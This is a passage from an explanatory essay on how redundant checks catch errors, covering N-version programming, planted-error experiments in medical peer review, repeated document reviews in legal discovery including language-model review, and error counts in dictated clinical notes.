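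Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. In the earlier example of 1,000 errors of unequal difficulty, two reviewers would each find about 300, with 130 in common. The formula would give 222 unseen errors, but there would be 530. Errors that neither reviewer can catch don't affect the estimate. If neither looks up references, A, B and C would be the same whether a brief contained 50 fabricated citations or none. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers find few errors in common, for example because one concentrates on the tables and the other on the prose. But when both have similar training and read in a similar way, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

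### Landau, Sagan and the value of duplication

Managers often cut a step because it duplicates another. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that public administrators were too quick to call duplication waste. His main claim, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), was that a system's probability of failure falls exponentially as it gains redundant parts. He took this idea from the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the residual-error formula applied to parts instead of checkers.

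Landau also argued, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its errors, presumably because it would have nothing to compare its results with. The accounts clerk K, for instance, confirmed that a page was missing by comparing an invoice with packing slips that someone streamlining the office might have thrown away.

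*The Arrogance of Optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) describes how Chrysler removed its slack by setting up an assembly line with no inventory of spare parts. A strike soon idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. Landau and Chisholm accept that there is a limit to what an organisation should spend on reliability, but they object that managers pursue efficiency before measuring whether the organisation does its job.

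Landau's calculation treats each part's performance as fixed, but people may work differently when they know others are checking too. Scott Sagan made this objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Sagan gives three reasons why adding guards could make a site less safe. One fault may disable all the guards at once, guards may slack off because they expect someone else to respond, and people who feel well protected may take more risks.

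All three can happen in an office. Reviewers who rely on the same database will all miss a case that it lacks. The junior doctors in Koppel's study left checking for allergies to the pharmacists. A lawyer who knows that a paralegal will check every citation may paste them in carelessly, so the draft starts with more errors. Shared causes can also defeat checks that look entirely separate on paper. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) discusses a DC-10 airliner that lost all three of its hydraulic systems together, which had been deemed impossible.

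How much slacking matters depends on numbers that nobody has. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) examines Sagan's illustrative model, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 84% effective as a group, four are 76% effective, and six are useless. Bunn instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The group's effectiveness then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100%. Bunn concludes that theory alone can't determine how many guards are enough, and recommends collecting data from simulated break-ins.

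If people are less careful because someone else is checking, they may become more careful when that person leaves, which would make the loss smaller than the formula gives. This seems much less likely for an unrecognised check. A lawyer who doesn't know that the typist catches wrong sums has no reason to check them less carefully while the typist is there or more carefully after the typist leaves.

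### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Software engineers once hoped that keeping the teams apart would be enough to make their errors independent. The method works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to write a program from the same specification without discussing it among themselves. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million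 random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The program versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together in only about 127 cases, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

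Many of the shared failures came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Programmers who had studied at different universities still made similar mistakes. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others. About half the faults involved two or more programs.

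Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be hard for everyone, and that debugging and testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The same could well be true of documents, since an author's rereading removes the errors that are easy to see and leaves the rest for later readers.

Their experiment used one fairly short program, and they say the result may not extend to others. But Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with AI systems as the programmers and again found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently (429 against 115). A vote among three versions still cut average failures by about two thirds.

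The tenfold excess in the original experiment is a poor guide to the effect in an office, because these programs failed so rarely. Assuming independence can understate the share of errors that get past two checks, and by a larger factor when each check is good. If two checkers each miss one error in 1,000 and their misses are independent, one error in a million gets past both. In the worst case they miss exactly the same errors, and one in 1,000 gets past both, a thousand times as many. For two reviewers who each miss 70% of errors, the figures are 49% and 70%, a ratio of only about 1.4.

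### What an office would have to measure

To judge whether a typist is dispensable, an office needs to know how many of the errors the typist catches would get past everyone who remains. It can't work this out from the typist's detection rate. Suppose that, of 1,000 errors, a typist would catch 100 and a paralegal 500. If the paralegal would catch all of the typist's 100, removing the typist lets no additional errors through. If the paralegal would catch none of them, 100 more errors get through, and if the two miss errors independently, 50 more do.

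The office could find out by having the typist write queries on a separate sheet for a few months while the paralegal works from an uncorrected copy. Somebody would then compare the two lists and make all the corrections before filing. Tierney recommends sorting errors into categories of similar difficulty, which would also show whether the typist catches a kind that nobody else does. The main drawback is that the typist would know about the test and probably look harder. Bunn mentions the same problem with guards, who know when an exercise is taking place. Unannounced planted errors avoid this problem, but they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

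If software will take over the check, the office also needs to know whether the software shares the drafter's blind spots, particularly when a language model wrote the draft. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the drafter's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently of the drafter. A ratio of one indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker tends to miss what the drafter gets wrong. The office would also have to count the new errors the software introduces, and repeat the measurements once the remaining staff have adjusted to the change.

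Removing the typist and waiting for complaints is a poor test for rare but serious errors. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software on which lives depend, no practical experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently, because the failure rates in question are so low. An office faces a milder version of this problem. Suppose one brief in 1,000 contains a disastrous error that only the typist would catch. An office that files 300 briefs a year has a 74% chance of seeing no such error in its first year without the typist. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would have to file about 3,000 briefs without a disaster, which would take ten years.

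## Planted-error experiments in peer review

An experimenter can plant errors in a document and soon find out who notices them, whereas waiting for real errors can take years. Several medical journals have tested their own referees this way. Because they know how many errors they planted, they can calculate the detection rate directly.

In a planted-error experiment, researchers take a sound manuscript, or invent one, and insert errors, keeping a list of them. They send it out for review and count how many of the errors each referee's report mentions. An ordinary submission goes to two or three referees, but a test paper can go to hundreds, so the researchers also learn how much referees differ.

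### Three papers and 607 reviewers

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether training improved the reviews of 607 referees for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They chose three published reports of randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and locations, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each report. The trials compared ways of organising clinical work, a subject that referees from any branch of medicine should be able to follow.

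The researchers asked all the referees to review the first paper, though not all did. They then invited one group to a one-day workshop, posted a self-teaching package to a second and gave the third no training. They sent out the second paper two to three months later and the third paper about six months after that. Two people who did not know which group each referee was in compared the reports with the list of errors, and their counts agreed closely.

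The referees missed most of the errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Weaker referees tended to drop out, so the slight rise doesn't show that practice helped. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued to later papers.

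Referees also differed considerably in how many errors they reported. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on disreputable publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. It would have been about 1.4 if every referee had had the same 29% chance of reporting each error, independently of the other errors. Some referees must have been better or more thorough than others, so a paper's protection depends partly on whom the editor asks.

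In all three papers, referees reported biased randomisation more often than any other error, meaning that something other than chance influenced who received which treatment. More than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect referees to find most major errors, particularly those about a study's context. If most referees look for biased randomisation first, a second referee will often repeat what the first one found.

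Training helped a little, at least for a while:

| Group | Major errors found in the second paper | Major errors found in the third paper | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

The trained referees found almost one more major error in the second paper than the untrained referees did, and took about as long to review it. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, gives averages of 117 minutes with training and 108.5 without. By the third paper the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each referee's starting score and the number of comparisons. But 91% of the self-taught group still recommended rejecting that paper, against 74% of the untrained group. The training covered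 what *BMJ* editors want from a review, so part of its effect may have been on what referees wrote down, but the lasting difference in their recommendations suggests that it did more than that. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

Schroter and colleagues did not pay the referees and told them that the papers were part of a study. Some referees may have tried harder because they knew they were being scored, and others may have tried less hard on a paper that would not be published. A few searched the literature and found the original papers. They either assumed that a published paper must be sound, or realised that their copy had been altered and looked harder.

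### Eight errors, then twenty-three

An earlier trial at the *BMJ* suggests that knowing about the test makes little difference. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, describes how Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal had recently accepted, on mental decline and mortality in older people. They sent it to about 420 referees, and the 221 who replied mentioned two of the errors on average. None mentioned more than five, and 16% mentioned none. One group did not know about the study, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the groups that did. Whether referees could see the authors' names or had to sign their reports also made no difference, although Boudreau cautions that with a few dozen referees in each group the trial could have missed a real effect. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, recounts the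 experiment in an imaginary conversation with Socrates, where a journal editor admits that some referees felt tricked and wrote angry letters.

Baxt and colleagues (1998), whose experiment Boudreau also covers, wrote a fake paper for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It reported that the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. For example, the supposed researchers had flipped a coin at midnight to choose the next day's treatment. The paper also included a few fabricated citations, which a referee could have discovered only by looking for the cited papers or by knowing the field well enough to be surprised by them. Two months earlier, the journal had warned its referees that it would assess them, without telling them how. It sent the paper to 262 of them and received 203 reviews, which failed to mention about two thirds of the major errors and three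 quarters of the minor ones.

### The same methods with a different result

In 2008 and 2009, Emerson and colleagues submitted an invented trial with planted errors to two orthopaedic journals. They used two versions with identical methods, one with a positive result and the other with no difference between the treatments. Of 238 referees, 210 returned reviews. Those who received the no-difference version reported an average of 0.85 planted errors, compared with 0.41 for those who received the positive version. The no-difference group also rated the methods lower (7.53 against 8.24), and 80% of them recommended publication, compared with 97% of the positive group.

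Mahoney found something similar in 1977, according to Boudreau. About 71% of referees noticed an internal contradiction in a paper when its results went against its hypothesis, but only about 31% noticed it when the results supported the hypothesis. Mahoney had only 67 reviews, spread over five versions of the paper, so chance could explain some of this difference.

Seifert and Hutchins's conditions for detecting an error help to explain Emerson's result. Both groups of referees had access to the same methods and presumably knew the same amount about trials. Their attention seems to have differed, perhaps because the referees who read a positive result had less reason to go back and look for errors. This also makes referees less independent, since everyone who reviews a paper reads the same result. If a positive result halves every referee's detection rate, a second referee helps least on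 the papers where the first is most likely to miss an error.

### Referees who stop listing

All these counts include only the errors that referees wrote down, and a referee may notice more. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, cited a test with eight planted errors as evidence that peer review does not work. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who had been one of the referees, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had told the journal that the paper contained fatal flaws, listed three of them and offered to look for more, but the editors never asked her to. She expected that many other referees had likewise written just enough to "hole the paper below the waterline" before going back to their own work.

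Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their referees may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper, and Boudreau makes the same point in suggesting that the counts are a lower bound on what referees detect. But stopping early can't explain all the misses. A referee who recommends revision or publication has a reason to list whatever needs correcting, yet in the *BMJ* training trial the referees who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. Almost all of Emerson's referees recommended publishing the positive version, so few of them can have stopped because they had found enough to reject it, yet they reported an average of less than half an error each.

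Boudreau argues that referees' verdicts matter more than their lists of errors. Only 15 of the 203 reviews of the migraine paper recommended acceptance, so the journal would almost certainly have rejected it. On this view, peer review filters out bad papers fairly well, even when no single referee lists most of their errors.

This is persuasive for papers as bad as that one. However, a referee who doesn't recommend acceptance may still recommend revision, and authors who revise a paper will mostly correct only the errors that someone has pointed out. The experimenters also didn't send out a version without planted errors, so nobody knows how many referees would have rejected the sound paper too. Boudreau thinks sending one out would have made a better test. The filter also seems to let through papers that look respectable. Emerson's invented trial was well designed apart from its planted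 errors, and most referees would have published either version.

### Adding a statistician

An error that a referee reports may still appear in print if the authors don't correct it. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, therefore measured the manuscripts themselves. They randomly divided 129 manuscripts into four groups at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal that normally sends each paper to two clinical referees. One group had the usual review, one also had a statistician, one had clinical referees who were sent a checklist, and one had both additions. Two evaluators who didn't know the group assignments scored each paper before and after review on 36 items, with total scores ranging from 36 to 180 points.

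Of these manuscripts, 115 completed the process. Papers that had the usual review gained 4.5 points, while those that a statistician had also reviewed, without a checklist, gained 9.1. Across all four groups, adding a statistician raised scores by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). The checklist added 0.9 points, which could have been due to chance. The improvement from adding a statistician was modest, and the papers a statistician had seen still averaged only about 90 to 100 points out of 180.

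The largest gains were in the description of quantitative methods and in clear reporting, where a statistician is likely to notice problems that two clinicians both miss. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a reviewer with different blind spots adds more than another of the same kind. But the statistician was also a third reader, and Boudreau points out that the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from that of an extra review. A smaller, earlier trial of 43 manuscripts at the same journal found an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

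Adding a specialist reviewer may affect which papers a journal accepts more than it improves the accepted papers. Boudreau describes a trial by Rethlefsen and colleagues (2025) in which three journals in the *BMJ* group added a librarian to check the literature searches in review articles. The revised papers did not report their searches noticeably better than those in the comparison group, but the rejection rate was 14 percentage points higher for papers assigned to a librarian. If the additional rejected papers were those with the worst searches, the librarians improved what the journals published, but the researchers could not detect this because they scored only revised papers.

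Much of what referees ask for never appears in the published paper. In one experiment, researchers reminded referees for 265 manuscripts to check whether the authors had reported ten basic items. These referees asked for clarification of 21% of the items, compared with 13% for 268 other manuscripts. When the researchers counted only the changes that authors made in papers that were published, the difference fell from eight percentage points to 2.6.

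### Before the referee and after

Journal editors also catch errors, but experiments that end with the referee's report can't measure how many. At *Medicina Clínica*, editors rejected 196 of 327 manuscripts before any referee saw them. The editor in Martyn's dialogue hopes the journal's staff will spot serious flaws in a study's design, but admits they usually lack the specialist knowledge to spot technical ones. An editor who queries a figure while preparing a paper for print might catch an error that both referees missed.

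An experimenter can test editors and referees together by submitting a flawed paper to a journal in the normal way. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of an obviously faulty cancer study to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it. Boudreau regards such results as typical of fringe journals. These tests expose journals that hardly check anything, but they don't separate the editor's contribution from the referees' at journals that do check papers.

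After publication, readers may find errors that everyone else missed. Martyn suggests counting a journal's subscribers, about 100,000 in his example, as reviewers too. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 articles on clinical trials and found that 24 had a published correction. Of the 38 errors corrected, six were serious enough to affect the study's conclusions. Many other errors stay in print. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* counted 131 mathematical or logical contradictions in 50 unretracted trial reports, although at least half of the reports had none. Authors, referees and editors had let all these contradictions through. Learning how many similar errors they had removed would require comparing the published reports with the original drafts.

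Authors who expect an expert to read their paper may recheck the calculations before submitting it. This effect of peer review is the hardest to observe, because referees never see the errors that authors have already corrected. Planted-error experiments can't measure it, since the experimenters insert the errors after the authors have finished.

Suppose authors would leave 1,000 errors in their papers if nobody reviewed them, but leave only 700 when they expect review, and referees catch 30% of those. Then 490 errors remain, and abolishing review would add 510. A planted-error experiment would correctly measure the 30% detection rate, but an estimate based on that rate would include only the 210 errors that referees catch. Authors might instead become careless because they rely on referees, as Sagan feared that guards would rely on other guards. If they left 1,200 errors when they expected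 review, 840 would remain afterwards, and abolishing review would add only 160.

No one knows which of these is closer to the truth. Cobo and colleagues observe that researchers have been unable to compare reviewed papers with papers that a journal publishes without review. Their own trial could not measure deterrence either, because they assigned papers to a statistician only after submission. Deterrence depends on what authors believe a reviewer will catch, so it might change if a journal replaced its reviewers with AI, even if the detection rate stayed the same.

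Peer review is worse than its reputation suggests at identifying a paper's errors, and at catching a few errors in a paper that looks sound and reports a welcome result. It is better at rejecting very bad papers, at least at established journals. No one has measured how much more careful it makes authors, or how many errors editors catch after the referees have finished. To start with the effect on authors, a journal could tell a random half of those who plan to submit that a statistician will check their figures, then compare the errors in the two groups' manuscripts as they arrive.

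## Repeated reviews of the same documents in legal discovery

Researchers can give the same documents to a second team and compare its decisions with the first team's, instead of planting errors. They have done this several times in legal discovery, where reviewing a company's files can cost millions of dollars. Many lawyers used to assume that having a person read every document was the most accurate method.

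### From collection to production

When Verizon bought MCI, another American telephone company, the US Department of Justice asked for documents to judge the effect on competition. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009) describes how Verizon responded. The work follows much the same steps for a government request as for a lawsuit.

Verizon collected 2.3 million documents from 83 employees, or *custodians*, as lawyers call people whose files they collect. Removing duplicates left 1.6 million, which 225 attorneys reviewed. One team coded whether each document was *responsive*, meaning that it fell within the request. Another looked for *privileged* documents, such as confidential legal advice, which a company may withhold. The review took about four months and cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document. Verizon then handed over 176,440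 documents, a step called *production*.

A legal team can check the quality of the coding before producing the documents. Ahmadia and colleagues (*13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference*, Journal of Technology Law & Policy, 2026) recommend drawing a random sample from all the reviewed documents. Qualified reviewers code the sample without seeing the original decisions, then look again at any documents where the two decisions conflict.

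If a party fails to produce responsive documents, a judge may tell the jury that it can assume they were unfavourable to that party. Producing too much is also risky. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) cites a case in which overproduction contributed to a company losing its right to keep documents privileged.

### Two more teams and two computer systems

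About two years after the Verizon review, Roitblat and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 of its documents. Two teams of five experienced reviewers each coded the whole sample without knowing the original decisions. Two companies also ran their own classification software on 1.8 million documents from the collection.

| Compared with the original review | Documents marked responsive | Agreement on all documents | Share of the original's responsive documents also marked |
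|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 24.2% | 75.6% | 48.8% |
| Team B | 28.8% | 72.0% | 53.9% |
| System C | 16.0% | 83.2% | 45.8% |
| System D | 16.9% | 83.6% | 52.7% |

Teams A and B agreed with each other on only 70% of the documents. Both systems agreed with the original review more often than either team did, so Roitblat and colleagues concluded that software could be a reasonable substitute for human reviewers.

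But overall agreement is a poor guide when most documents are irrelevant. The original attorneys marked only 488 of the 5,000 as responsive, so someone who marked nothing would have agreed with them 90% of the time, more often than any team or system. The systems marked fewer documents than the teams did, which tends to raise their agreement. They also did better on measures that correct for chance, so marking fewer documents can't explain the whole difference.

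Agreement between reviewers also does not show who was right. Oot, a senior lawyer at Verizon and co-author of the study, settled the 1,487 cases in which Teams A and B disagreed. The documents he judged responsive, plus those both teams had marked, came to 955. The original attorneys had marked only 216 of them. If the 955 are correct, the original review, which the government had accepted, missed 77% of the responsive documents. If the original review was correct, the later reviewers wrongly added 739. The later reviewers may also just have interpreted the request more broadly.

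Pólya's method of estimating unseen errors doesn't help here because it assumes that readers mark nothing by mistake, which is reasonable for misprints but not for judgements about relevance. Team A marked 1,209 documents as responsive and Team B 1,438, with 580 in common, so the formula gives about 3,000 responsive documents in a sample of 5,000.

### Whose answer counts as correct

Grossman and Cormack use a small example to explain *overlap*, the number of documents that two reviewers both mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Suppose Ana marks documents W, X, Y and Z as relevant, and Ben marks V, W and X. Both marked two of the five documents, so the overlap is 40%. The overlap between Teams A and B was 28%.

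The same example shows why calculating recall and precision requires a decision about which documents are really relevant. If Ana's list is correct, Ben found two of the four relevant documents (50% recall), and two of his three choices were right (67% precision). If Ben's list is correct, Ana has 67% recall and 50% precision. If a senior lawyer instead decides that V, W, X and Y are relevant, Ana and Ben both have 75% recall, but her precision is 75% and his is 100%. If all three people overlooked another relevant document, none of these figures would change.

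The choice of standard matters just as much with real documents. Team A's recall was 77% when Grossman and Cormack measured it against Oot's decisions, but 49% against the original review.

### Searching the Enron emails

Grossman and Cormack compared manual review with software-assisted review using data from a 2009 exercise run by TREC, a US government programme that tests search technology. The organisers wrote document requests for an imaginary lawsuit, and the participants searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

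A team from the University of Waterloo used software first developed for filtering spam. Reviewers searched for relevant documents and labelled what they found, and the software used these labels to rank the rest. The reviewers then read and labelled the highest-ranked documents, which improved the ranking. A company called H5 wrote many narrow search queries and refined them against samples. On average, the two methods required people to read only 1.9% of the collection.

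For comparison, law students or professional reviewers coded a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request, and Grossman and Cormack used those results to estimate how well the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. The participants could appeal the reviewers' decisions to a senior attorney, whose ruling was final.

| Subject of the request | Recall with software | Precision with software | Manual recall | Manual precision |
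|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 69.2% | 25.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| Football and betting on it | 76.1% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 84.7% | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. When relevant documents are rare, even a little carelessness can reduce precision to 5%. Suppose 300 of 100,000 documents are relevant. Reviewers who find 225 of them but wrongly mark 4% of the irrelevant ones as relevant will select about 4,200 documents, of which about 5% are relevant.

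Some of the misses are harder to excuse. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected but that the software-assisted teams and the senior attorney considered responsive. They judged that 65% were responsive under any reasonable reading and only 4% were debatable. One reviewer looking for documents about football rejected an email asking a colleague to pay $80 for fantasy football.

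The choice of teams favoured software, because Grossman and Cormack picked the two of the eleven participating teams that they expected to do best, and Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry. The results therefore show that good software-assisted review can beat ordinary manual review, but they don't show that it usually does.

### Language models on the first pass

A lawyer can give a language model instructions much like those for human reviewers and have it label every document. Keeling's *Results Are In* summarises a 2026 study in which the law firm Redgrave compared this method with a conventional review. The firm used aiR for Review, a product of the software company Relativity, on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that a company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules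 on marketing drugs.

Robinson (2026), in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*, reports that one lawyer spent about 18 hours writing 43 versions of the language model's instructions. In the conventional review, software ranked the documents, and 24 people spent about 1,123 hours coding the 34,409 it selected. An expert at Redgrave then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results, and judged 73 responsive. The language model had found 64 of these, a recall of 88%, and the conventional review had found 47, or 64%. Precision was 29% for the model and 39% for the conventional review, so the model selected about 160 irrelevant documents in the sample and the conventional review selected about 73.

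Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that people had the final say in the conventional review but not in the language model's. If the human reviewers' decisions are also applied to the model's selections, its recall falls to 59.5%, slightly below the conventional review's. Without a human filter on either method, recall is 97% for the older software and 88% for the model. The older software's lead is less impressive because it had selected three quarters of the collection.

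But by Cormack and Grossman's figures, the software in the conventional review put about 71 of the 73 responsive documents in front of the reviewers, who rejected about 24 of them. If the expert was right, human reading was the weakest step. Cormack and Grossman also report that an older method of their own, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, did about as well as the language model.

Keeling and other colleagues describe a second test in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, using 1,600 documents from a client's closed case. The model's recall was 83.9% and its precision 84.7%. They excluded about 6% of the documents beforehand because these had no readable text, or too little or too much for the tool. The model was probably a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so current models may well do better. The article cites an earlier study that reports 96% recall and 60% precision in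 another legal matter.

### A quality check that reported 100%

The quality check in Redgrave's conventional review estimated that reviewers had found 100% of the responsive documents. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, explains how the estimate could be so far from 64%. The check sampled only the documents that the software had set aside as unlikely to be responsive, not those that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The software had also learned from these mistakes because it was trained on the reviewers' decisions.

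Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a random sample of the whole collection because it avoids this problem. The sample should also include anything that lawyers discarded earlier. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) expects courts to let parties use search terms to remove documents before a language model reviews them. Neither a person nor the model would then read the excluded documents.

Sampling still depends on the person who codes the sample. After Redgrave's expert had finished, the researchers showed him the model's reasons for selecting documents that he had rejected. He changed ten of them to responsive and six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had originally missed at least 12% of the responsive documents. Cameron points out that the model may instead have persuaded him of something false, which would be automation bias. The study doesn't show which happened,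 because no second expert checked the changes and nobody tried to persuade him to reject documents he had accepted.

Even so, there are strong reasons not to have people read every document. Separate teams disagree about which documents are responsive, professionals miss obvious ones, and the people running a review can think it is complete when it has missed a third of what they wanted. A lawyer who replaces exhaustive reading with software and a well-designed sample may find more and have a better idea of what is missing.

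A sample is much less useful for finding a single important document. Each document in Redgrave's collection had about a 2% chance of being among the 1,000 the expert read. Recall also counts a decisive email the same as a routine one.

### What a responsive label leaves out

While coding documents, a reviewer might notice that everyone sends copies to a manager whose files nobody has collected, or that a custodian has no emails for all of March. They might also find a privileged email that the privilege team missed, or evidence of a fraud unrelated to the case. A reviewer who reports any of these is acting as an implicit check. None of the studies above counted these reports, so their scores can't show what a company loses when it replaces the reviewers.

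Their designs would also have made some of these discoveries nearly impossible. Someone reading 5,000 documents drawn at random from more than a million can't tell that one person's March emails are missing. Ranking causes a similar problem in ordinary work because reviewers see documents in order of likely relevance rather than by sender or date.

The reviewers often lacked other things that Seifert and Hutchins consider necessary for detecting errors. Roitblat and colleagues say that few, if any, of Verizon's 225 attorneys knew much about the business issues before they started. Redgrave's reviewers had an average of about two minutes per document. The Waterloo team spent about three seconds on each document its software ranked, which is enough to recognise an email about football but probably not to consider who else should have received it. The document coders whom Blomberg and colleagues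 studied were better able to detect errors because they knew their client's files.

William Hamilton, a law professor writing in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, says that reviewers typically asked only whether a document was responsive, and that their work produced "classifications, not meaning". He knows the field, but his account is testimony rather than measurement. A lawyer's recollection that a contract reviewer once found the crucial email would also be testimony, and wouldn't show how often reviewers overlooked such emails.

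The Enron emails give some reason to doubt that reviewers report wrongdoing they weren't asked to find. A professional reviewer looking for documents about shredding rejected an email that said "I'll be shredding 'till 11am". Someone who misses this when asked to find it seems unlikely to report it while looking for emails about football. On the other hand, an unexpected crime may stand out more than the hundredth routine document, and a label of "not responsive" wouldn't show whether the reviewer had mentioned the document to a supervisor.

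A firm could test this by removing a month of one custodian's emails from a training collection, adding a few messages about an unrelated fraud, and recording what reviewers report without being asked. It could give a language model the same documents twice, once with the usual instructions and once also asking it to report anything odd.

Software may well be better at some of this. A program that counts each custodian's emails by week will find a gap in March more reliably than a tired attorney, if someone thinks to run it. Hamilton expects language models to identify the important people in a dispute and when they became involved, which could expose a missing custodian. But Cameron notes that Redgrave tested only yes-or-no labels, not summaries or chronologies, which have no simple answer key.

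Privilege is easier to test because lawyers already code documents for it. Verizon's attorneys did, but Roitblat and colleagues did not use those privilege decisions in their study. In November 2026, Amazon's cloud computing business announced AI tools for legal work, including privilege assessment. The announcement gave no error rate for this work, according to *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures* (Robinson, 2026), though the company says that attorneys keep control of the decision. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) considers human review of an AI tool's privilege decisions part of the supervising attorney's duty.

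If nobody on the producing side notices that a manager's files are missing, the other side in the lawsuit still might, but it has to work this out from the documents it receives. WilmerHale reports that courts remain reluctant to let one party investigate how another conducted its review unless there is evidence of a specific deficiency.

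## Error counts before and after each human stage in transcription and editing

The discovery researchers gave the same documents to separate teams and then had to decide which team was right. When a document passes from one person to the next, researchers can instead save each version and count its errors. The drop in errors between two versions measures what the person in between contributed.

To count errors before and after a human stage, researchers need an independent standard to check the text against, such as a recording of the dictation. The drop in the error count is a net figure, since an editor who corrects 50 errors and introduces five lowers the count by only 45.

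### From dictation to signed note

The clearest example comes from medical dictation. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, compared successive versions of 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. To create a reference transcript, a pharmacy or medical student played each recording repeatedly at different speeds and wrote out what the doctor had said.

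| Version | Errors | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 8,161 | 7.4 | 209 | 468 | 138 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 129 | 41 | 32 |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 0.3 | 92 | 21 | 17 |

An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's future care. In one case the software transcribed "Rapamune", which prevents organ rejection, as "Verapamil", a heart drug.

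The transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors, and the doctors then removed 29% of those that remained. Of the clinically significant errors, the transcriptionists removed 91% and the doctors removed 49% of the rest. The doctors seem to have been better at catching clinically significant errors than errors in general, although this is based on only 41 cases.

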